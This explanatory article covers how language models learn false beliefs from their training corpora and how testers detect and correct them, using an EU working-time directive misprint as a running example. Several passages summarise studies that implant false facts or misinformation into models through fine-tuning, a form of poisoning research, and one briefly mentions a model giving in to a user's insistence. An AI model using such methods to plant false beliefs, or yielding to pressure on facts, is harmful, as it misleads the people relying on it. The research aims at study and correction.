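# How a Model Can Find and Remove False Beliefs Learned from Its Training Data

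## False beliefs in a trained model, and what correcting one involves

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that can contain trillions of words, and the trained model uses what it learned to answer questions, draft letters or write code. Any corpus of that size contains mistakes, such as misprints, outdated rules, retracted studies and rumours. A model can learn these mistakes and can also form others that appear in no document. Finding and removing such errors after training draws on model editing (changing particular facts in a model), unlearning (making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material) and a much older philosophical literature about how a rational person should revise beliefs.

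### From documents to weights

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. With $\theta$ for the weights and $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ for the tokens, training lowers the loss

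$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. For each batch of text the training program works out which change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. Where the corpus has "A swallow is a bird", the move makes "bird" slightly more probable after "A swallow is a". Then the program goes on to the next batch.

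Training does not store each fact as a separate item. The model uses the same weights for every sentence, and each update changes many of them at once. A company can correct a wrong phone number in its customer database by editing one record, but a model has no such record to edit. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier studies that locate factual associations mainly in one type of layer, so the storage is not completely diffuse. But it also cites a result showing that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of texts) on "A is B" does not teach it that B is A, which would make no sense if the model stored facts like a database.

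Counting sentences in the corpus is also not enough to determine what a model believes. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge from pretraining data into a model, treats a fact as learned once the model correctly answers at least one question linking the subject to the answer. Models recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not explain which facts they learned or which they later forgot.

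### What it means for a model to believe something

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, define a model's belief as a proposition that the model considers true, whether or not it is. Knowledge has to be correct; a belief does not. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all propositions that ordinary language can express, and let $\Gamma$ be a function that returns True for the ones the model considers true. The model's beliefs are then

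$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, b \in \mathcal{S} \mid \Gamma(b) = \text{True} \,\},$$

and a false belief is a member of $\mathcal{B}$ that is factually wrong.

The definition does not specify how to observe $\Gamma$. One philosophical answer, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs if crediting it with them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a range of models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases, in three domains. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision (such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease) or a bet at stated odds. From a model's answers to some of the requests, they inferred its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases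 in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The experiment supports using the word "belief" for strong models, but the cases concerned uncertain matters described in the prompt, so it does not show that a model's answers about facts remembered from the corpus are as predictable.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) discusses two views of language models. On one, a model simulates the many writers of its training text and has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever writer it is imitating. On the other, it resembles a database, which can hold contradictory entries and does not aim to be correct. Against both, the paper notes that later stages of training reward truthful and consistent answers, which pushes a model towards one worldview, though nobody knows how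 far. If the simulator view is even partly right, a correction may work when the model answers as a helpful assistant but fail when the context leads it to imitate another kind of writer.

For correcting errors, it is enough to say that a model believes a proposition if it treats the proposition as true in its answers and reasoning. Belief comes in degrees, so *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures belief depth by whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. One of the paper's models, fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, held the belief only partially. It applied the law when solving physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

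### Explicit and implicit beliefs

Niwa and colleagues call a belief explicit if the proposition appears directly in the training data and the model has learned it unchanged. They call a belief implicit if the model has assembled it from separate pieces of information or by analogy. In their example, a corpus contains the statement that fish have gills and the remark that swallows fly as if swimming. A model that combines the two could come to believe that swallows are fish and have gills, and so answer "yes" to "Do swallows have gills?" This example is conceptual, but they went on to suppress false beliefs in real models.

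Cleaning the corpus therefore cannot eliminate every false belief. The belief about swallows came from an accurate sentence about fish and a harmless simile, and deleting either would remove something worth learning.

Explicit errors can at least be traced to a specific text. The European Union's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002) regulates the working time of drivers and other crew in road transport. Article 9(b) makes employers responsible for recording that time and requires the records to be kept for "at least two years after the end of the period covered". The French version, *Directive 2002/15/CE* (2002), appeared in the Official Journal of 23 March 2002 with "au moins un an" (at least one year). A corrigendum, an official notice of correction, later changed this to two years. But a corrigendum leaves the original page as it was, and Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist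 in AI training data*, found the uncorrected wording both in a public dataset of EU law and on the open web.

A model trained on such text could easily learn that the period is one year. Gracia reports no model's answer on this article, so the belief is a supposition, but it is useful for following a correction from start to finish because both the error and the right answer come from official sources. The case also shows how an explicit error can lead to implicit ones. A model that believes the period is one year may conclude that a haulier was free to shred timesheets 18 months after the period they covered, a claim that perhaps no document makes.

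### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model how long a haulier must keep these records, and the model answers "one year". It may have answered this way because it learned a false belief. If so, it will tend to give the same period when someone rewords the question, and will write it into a document-retention policy even if the prompt doesn't mention the directive. Correcting the error then requires changing what the model has learned.

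The model may instead have learned nothing about the period and guessed a plausible number. If asked twenty times, it might give different answers, such as six months, one year and five years, though a model can also make the same guess every time. Either way, there is no belief to remove, so someone has to supply the fact or train the model to say that it does not know. According to the work that *The Future of Facts* reviews, models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and the training can make them hallucinate, which means stating made-up things fluently.

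A model sometimes appears to guess at a fact that it has encoded but cannot retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates such facts from those a model has not encoded, using 4 million responses from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, frontier models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts tested, and many errors that earlier work had attributed to missing knowledge were failures of retrieval. Models recovered some of the facts they had failed to retrieve when they were allowed to reason before answering. Other encoded facts appear only when a tester samples answers with some randomness, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes.

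*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) traces many such errors to the first token of the answer. The model starts with the wrong token, but if the tester supplies the right one, it completes the answer and often recognises it as correct. The test is weakened by the information this cue carries about the answer. For the directive, supplying "two" would give away nearly the whole answer. Still, where the model has the right fact but has trouble retrieving it, the remedy is to change how the model retrieves it.

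A model may also know the two-year rule but misapply it, which is a reasoning error rather than a false belief. The two years run from the end of the period covered, so an employer must keep records for January to March 2024 until the end of March 2026. A model that counts from 1 January 2024 will let the employer discard them three months early. To avoid this error, the model needs to lay out its steps or have something check the dates. Retraining it on the text of Article 9(b) would be wasted effort because it already knows the rule.

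Finally, a model can state a falsehood that it does not believe. A user may have asked for the wording of the directive as first printed in French, or for a scene in which a careless manager gets the rule wrong, or may have insisted on one year until the model went along. Correcting the last case means changing the model's tendency to give in. It is hard, though, to establish that a model does not believe what it has just asserted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is easy to catch a model in two contradictory assertions, but if the model only produces text and takes no actions, it is not obvious what evidence should decide which one it believes.

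### Where a correction can end

Once a false belief has come to light, there are four states in which a correction might leave the model.

1. Rejection: the model treats the claim as false. It no longer accepts that the period is one year. This says nothing about what the period is, and the gap is a general one. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if it were no longer 10 Downing Street. There are many candidates and little reason to prefer any of them, so a bare denial leaves the model's related answers undetermined.
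2. Suspension: the model neither asserts nor denies the claim. This suits someone who has the French and English texts side by side, sees that they conflict, and has not found the corrigendum.
3. Replacement: the model asserts the right claim, two years, and relies on it when it drafts a policy or works out a date.
4. Qualification: the model keeps the claim but attaches a date, a source or a scope. "The French text of 23 March 2002 gave one year, and a corrigendum changed it to two" is true, and a legal historian would want the model to retain it.

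The best correction to the belief about the directive replaces it and qualifies the replacement. "Two years" should be described as the directive's minimum, because Article 10 lets member states apply rules that protect workers better. Vague claims need different treatment. Hase and colleagues cite "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which one dataset labels as true, and argue that a model should respond to such a vague sentence by disputing that anyone can judge it true or false as it stands.

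Suspending judgment is also hard to specify in a model, because a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can give the answer "one year" a probability of 50%, or it can give a probability near 100% to a sentence that expresses uncertainty. Hase and colleagues point out that editing one need not change the other, and that nobody knows which reflects a given model's real degree of confidence.

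### Why telling the model is not enough

To reach any of these states, a person or the model itself has to notice that a belief is suspect, check it against evidence, and decide whether it is wrong, disputed or true only in some contexts. If it is wrong, the next steps are to trace it to its source documents where they exist, change the documents or the weights, and test whether the belief is gone and whether the model has lost anything else.

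Telling the model about the corrigendum in an ordinary conversation does not change its weights. The correction becomes part of the input, so the model will probably agree and may answer correctly for the rest of the conversation, but the next user's conversation starts without it. Products that keep notes between conversations put those notes back into the input, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

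A belief that a model takes from its prompt can be shallow. Slocum and colleagues had one model write 20 prompts for each of a set of false facts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and gave the most effective one to another model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Llama used the false fact in its work, but its adherence dropped substantially when a further instruction told it to answer according to what it actually believed. It also often gave up the claim over four turns of debate. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, it presented such a fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of responses. When it went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in its internal activity well above their usual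 level as it processed text asserting the fact.

Both experiments used a falsehood to contradict a true belief. A user's correction does the reverse, which may be easier or harder. Special training can also make prompts more effective. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the same model on documents about some ten thousand false facts, with each fact placed in a marked slot before its document, and the 9% rose to 86% for facts that were not in its training. Even so, a fact in that slot affects the model only while it is in the prompt.

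Changing a model's weights makes a correction last, but it does not necessarily revise a belief. Hase and colleagues observe that because pretraining uses a fixed corpus, it never requires a model to learn that the world has changed and adjust its other beliefs to match. A few more training steps may therefore make "two years" the more likely continuation without changing related beliefs, so the model may still advise the haulier to shred the timesheets after 18 months.

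## Which errors training filters out and which it keeps

A corpus often contains an error alongside the right answer. A model may read "two years" in the English text of the working-time directive and "un an" in uncorrected copies of the French one, and nothing in pretraining marks either as correct. Suppose that the same words always lead up to the answer, that a fraction $f$ of the documents then give the right answer, and that the rest all give the same wrong one. If the model assigns the right answer a probability $p$, its average loss at that point is

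$$-f \log p - (1-f)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = f$. With nothing else to go on, a model does best by copying the frequencies in its corpus, whichever answer is true.

The training data usually contains other clues. A correct rule predicts the answers to many other questions, and a document's style or source may show how well it agrees with the rest of the corpus. These clues sometimes point to the truth but can also point to an error.

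### Random errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether anything beyond frequency favours the right answer. Krestnikov trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the training data the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

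Random errors should be harder to learn than correct solutions, because a model has to memorise each error separately, whereas one rule yields all the correct solutions. But a consistent false rule may be just as easy to learn as the true one.

A simple way to score the models is to compare the probabilities they give to one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. This comparison is misleading because a model that only copies frequencies can score well on it. Suppose a mistake can take $N$ forms and the model has not memorised which of them the corpus contains for this problem. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the mistakes, so each gets $0.5/N$, or 0.1 if there are five. The right solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, although the model still gives wrong solutions half the total probability.

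Krestnikov therefore weighed the right solution against all $N$ wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. If the model gives the right solution a probability $c$ and the wrong ones probabilities $w_1, \ldots, w_N$, the right solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_N}.$$

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. A model that copies frequencies scores 50% no matter how many forms the mistake can take, so only a score above 50% shows that something favours the truth.

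| Weights in the model | Random errors: one-to-one comparisons won by the right solution | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, only the largest model favoured the right solutions, and by 9 points rather than the 37 that the one-to-one comparison suggests. Small models also spread probability over wrong solutions they have never seen, so their low scores do not show a preference for errors. After training on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model reached 64.1% and the largest 99.7%, when the share should have been 100%. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to every problem, the advantage appeared in models with 12 million weights or more and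 was 59.4% at 86 million.

The right solutions had no advantage over those from one consistent false rule at any size. The scores are slightly under 50% mainly because the false rule produced shorter solutions, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3%. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a fixed set of substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models gave the true version the higher probability in 46 to 49% of pairs. This comparison is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

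### What makes an error survive

The experiments started from the idea that lowering the loss amounts to compressing the corpus, and that a rule has a shorter description than a list of unrelated mistakes. If this explains why the truth has an advantage, the advantage should be larger over more complicated false rules.

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued for this using corpora with several false rules, one of which the program picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the right solution's win rate in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument because the right solution's share of the probability hardly changed (47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two). The second rule had only split the wrong solutions' probability between two forms. In a further test, a false rule with 64 constants to memorise did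 about as well against the truth as one with four.

The right answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed the rule for picking one of them in the corpus. In a model with 474 million weights, the right answer's share was 54.9% when the pick was random. It fell to 43.4% when the pick depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. Patterns involving two or three digits, which are harder to learn, gave about 49%. The gap between random and learnable picks persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion weights.

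The model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the learnable error, the particular wrong answer that the corpus pattern selected. The right answer had 65.1% of their combined probability. That share is low, which may mean that the model partly learned the error or only that it was less sure of its arithmetic. The results Krestnikov saved cannot separate the two explanations.

One false rule was an exception to the finding about consistent rules. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. Correct solutions had a share of 55.6% against this rule at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unknown which properties of a false rule let it survive. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics.

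### How often the error appears

A model's preference for a consistent error grows quickly as the error becomes more common. Krestnikov's smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Large numbers of random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-weight model gave them 36.1%.

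These models learned the truth and the error together, but a developer who updates an existing model with new text starts from one that already has beliefs. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this case by continuing the pretraining of four models on statements about 52 well-established facts. Some of the statements gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5 to 9% of questions. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The models still favored the truth in the even mixture, probably because they had already learned it.

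The proportion of answers that matched neither option stayed at roughly 25 to 35% in this experiment, so the models did not simply become more hesitant. Their beliefs tended to change abruptly after long stable periods. A conflict about something new to the model can turn out differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model, on invented biographies with conflicting details, such as two universities for the same person. The model's internal computation moved towards a confident answer until the last few layers, where it became uncertain. A model trained on biographies without conflicts kept converging on an answer through those layers.

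The number of times a model must see an error to learn it is unclear. When Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts, its rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, and using more helped implant the least plausible ones. But in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 short statements for each false capital, and the models then favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions.

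The results differ partly because the researchers tested for belief in different ways. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models in a game where a fixed program picked a card as the capital based on the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. Training on false statements raised picks of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true ones. Repeating a sentence in training can therefore change a model's direct answer much more than it changes decisions that depend on the fact.

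Frequency can also produce a false belief even when every document is correct. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical corpus that contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model can greatly reduce its loss by learning that "red" follows "shoes are", whatever the brand. In effect it learns $P(\text{colour} \mid \text{shoes})$ instead of $P(\text{colour} \mid \text{brand}, \text{shoes})$, and it answers "red" for Brand B. Learning both facts would reduce the loss further, so the shortcut remains because training is incomplete or the model's capacity is limited.

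The model may still assign a low probability to the rarer fact. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B correctly answered 16% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. But when they searched for the model's most probable answers, the results included the right answer for 37% of the questions.

### Popular misconceptions

Training is more likely to keep a popular misconception than a random mistake, because many people repeat the misconception in much the same form, often without mentioning that anyone disputes it. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat such falsehoods, such as the claim that blood type influences personality, and found that they do.

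A model that repeats a misconception may also have learned the right answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 164 of the TruthfulQA questions. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful. Fine-tuning on true answers to the other questions raised this to 74%, and on false answers lowered it to 10%. Because the training and test questions have no facts in common, the true answers could not have taught the model the facts it needed for the test.

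Joshi and colleagues explain the result with personas, groups of writers who share recognisable features and tend to be right or wrong together. They propose that fine-tuning changed which group the model imitated. They supported this idea by training small models on equations from four artificial writers. In one corpus, two writers were usually right about every operation and two were usually wrong. In the other, each writer was right about different operations, so no group was reliable overall. When the corpus contained a reliable group, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) was better at predicting whether the model's next answer would be truthful.

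The gain on TruthfulQA may also have a simpler cause. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions have a false premise and that "no" is often the correct answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say "no" more often. A wrong answer to such a question is also weak evidence of a false belief, since the model may be imitating people who hold it.

During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. They asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It kept the claim about arson arrests, asserting them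 in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. The count varied a lot between three training runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), so the exact rate means little. More importantly, the model could lose the figure of 183 and still describe arrests for arson, so checking only for that figure would have missed the false story.

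### Sources that appear reliable

A model cannot look up whether a document is true, but it can learn which kinds of document agree with the rest of the corpus. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why next-token prediction rewards this. Imagine documents that each make two statements. With probability $\rho$ both are true, and otherwise both have random content. A model that can tell from the first statement which sort of document it is reading will predict the second one better. If there are very many possible answers, it saves

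$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of loss on the second answer. This is one bit when half the documents are true and almost nothing when nearly all of them are. Small transformers trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

The argument depends on false statements occurring together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect, because the labels record whether an article describes an event as having happened, and an article that correctly denies a rumour can have an event labelled certainly false without containing an error. Another problem is that "true" in the small models means the most frequent answer in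 the training data, so a widespread error would count as true and a document that corrected it would look unreliable.

Preferences for style show the same dependence on the majority. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, with one set of details in one style and a conflicting set in another. The model gave details from newspaper-style texts a higher probability than those from novel-style texts in 63.9% of comparisons, and details from correctly spelled texts a higher probability than those from poorly spelled texts in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the researchers added other documents that agreed equally often with the newspaper-style and novel-style versions, and it reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novel-style version.

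In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from its later statements. They used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and replaced famous people's names with meaningless aliases.

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers. A definition linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two random strings, or tags. Under the reliable tag, the definition always agreed with the answers, so "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen". Under the unreliable tag, it never did.
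2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Both tags now came before correct definitions, but the model had no answers from which to learn this.
3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned afterwards, though nobody had designed it to. The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

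A source's good record could also outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. In a variant where the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones. If the same happens in ordinary pretraining, a model is more likely to learn an error from an official journal than a correction from an obscure web page.

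Nobody has shown that it does, since these experiments used artificial data. The mechanism is also unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, a weight change that fitted a reliably tagged definition was more likely to also improve answers to related questions, but they could not establish why. They also could not explain why definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag when they asked the model directly for the person behind an alias. Developers can add reliability labels to documents instead of relying on such an effect.

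Models do not always favour the claim from the more reputable source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting information in the prompts of 13 models. The models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The experiment used prompts, and repetition may have a different effect in training.

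### The errors to expect in a trained model

If ten websites misprint a date in ten different ways, the correct date can easily remain the most probable answer. Errors are most likely to survive training when they are consistent across documents, repeated often and seldom contradicted. There is some direct evidence that contradiction matters. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of a false rule against another kind of problem, the 86-million-weight model favoured the right solution in 60.5% of comparisons, up from 51.4%. The real gain may be smaller, because this test used the one-to-one comparison.

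The French misprint in the working-time directive has most of these features. Every uncorrected copy repeats the same formal wording from an official source, and a model may not connect the corrigendum with the article it corrects. The English text contradicts the misprint, but Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs from training carried over only imperfectly from one language to another. Corrections may also carry over imperfectly, in which case a model could answer "two years" in English and "un an" in French. Comparing the model's answers in the two languages would expose that error, but not one that the corpus repeats in both.

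## Finding suspect beliefs from the model's answers and internal states

A tester can look for errors using only the model. They can ask the same question in French and English, repeat it, ask related questions, read the model's internal activity, or ask the model to review its answers. Each method gives a signal, usually a score, that makes some answers look more suspect than others.

Most studies rate such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1. Many of the wrong answers in these tests come from guesses or failed retrievals rather than false beliefs, so a score can have a high AUROC and still miss the false beliefs.

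### Uncertainty across repeated answers

A model that is only guessing how long a haulier must keep records may answer differently each time it is asked. Comparing the wording of its answers would exaggerate the differences, because "one year" and "twelve months" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's answers differ in meaning (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

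1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in most of their tests), with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. A program puts answers that do into the same cluster.
3. The program works out the probability $p_c$ of each cluster and computes the semantic entropy,

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of the answers that fall in the cluster. If five of ten answers mean one year, three mean two years and two mean six months, then

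$$SE = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

If all ten answers mean one year, the entropy is 0. It is also 0 if they all mean two years, so the score measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are correct.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues also applied it to longer texts. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy for each question. The clustering sometimes went wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer.

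Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, and they state that it does not suit consistent errors that a model learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on self-consistent errors, where the model's default answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 for these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. Some of the scores for self-consistent errors are below chance, probably because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for perfect agreement but did not select the right answers that way.

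Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors in these tests, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common in models of up to 72 billion weights. Semantic entropy may therefore detect a smaller share of errors as models grow.

Repeating a question tests only one wording of it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness for questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. For 62% of the errors, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, every variation produced a confident wrong answer. For the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once.

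The first group probably includes some lucky guesses, since the model answered a typical question in it correctly in only 13 to 17% of rewordings. The second group was also less firm than it looked. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The remaining 4% are the best candidates for false beliefs. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of them on average.

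Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean an error that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it to mean an error that persists however the question is phrased.

### Consistency with related answers

A model may give the same answer every time and still contradict it in other answers. If a model says that a haulier may shred timesheets after 18 months and also that the haulier must still have them at that point, one of the two answers is wrong. A tester can tell this without knowing the rule. Consistency checks test whether a model's answers can all be true together.

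*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both has certainly made an error. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is as consistent as a model that gets both right.

Gorbett and colleagues used the pairs to study errors that two models share. When both models accepted a false claim, both also accepted its true counterpart in 71 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the check exposed most of these errors. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to answer "yes" to almost anything. After correcting for that tendency, the researchers found that the check exposed 30 to 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected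 the true one.

A false belief can also conflict with facts that are related less directly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, surrounded each of 2,000 facts with about eight related ones. For the fact that Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, these might include other details of his career. A language model proposed the related facts, and human experts checked them. Let $\hat p^*$ be how often the model answers the main question correctly and $\hat p_i$ how often it answers the $i$th of $m$ related questions correctly. The neighbourhood score is

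$$S = \hat p^* \left( \hat p_1 \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_m \right)^{1/m}.$$

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is the cube root of 0.4, or about 0.74. A model that always gets even one related question wrong scores 0, however well it does on the others.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues tested whether this score predicts how well a belief holds up against misleading prompts. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading material to the prompts. The model's accuracy fell to 33.8%, so even an answer that a model gives every time can be easy to change.

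The main experiment again used only facts that a model had answered correctly every time. The prompts contained remarks by other AI agents that either gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible but wrong candidate. The table compares the 35% of facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and the 35% with the lowest.

| Model | Drop in accuracy, high scores | Drop in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
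| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

These results concern true beliefs, and Xu and colleagues needed the right answers to compute the score. The score identifies which true beliefs are fragile, but does not by itself find false ones. A tester could instead score how well the model's answers agree with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. That would expose a false belief that the model has not connected to the rest of what it knows.

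But a well-connected false belief would pass a consistency check. A model that believes the retention period is one year may advise shredding timesheets after 18 months, draft a one-year policy and tell an inspector that older records need not exist, and these answers all agree. These connections may also make the belief harder to remove, if what Xu and colleagues found for true beliefs holds for false ones.

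A tester also has to decide which related questions to ask. Niwa and colleagues get candidate questions from the explanations a model gives for its answers. In Deductive Closure Training, a model generates statements, checks them against each other, and then trains on its own inferences. Finding a contradiction does not show which of the conflicting answers is false.

### How a truth probe works

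A tester can also examine the model's internal states. As the model processes a sentence, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe uses these numbers to predict whether the sentence is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes, the simplest type, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

1. They assembled statements with a label of true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
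2. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations $h$ of one layer at the final token.
3. They subtracted the average activations $\mu$ and adjusted a list of weights $w$ so that

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

came close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

This training leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction, because statements whose activations lie further along it get a higher probability of being true.

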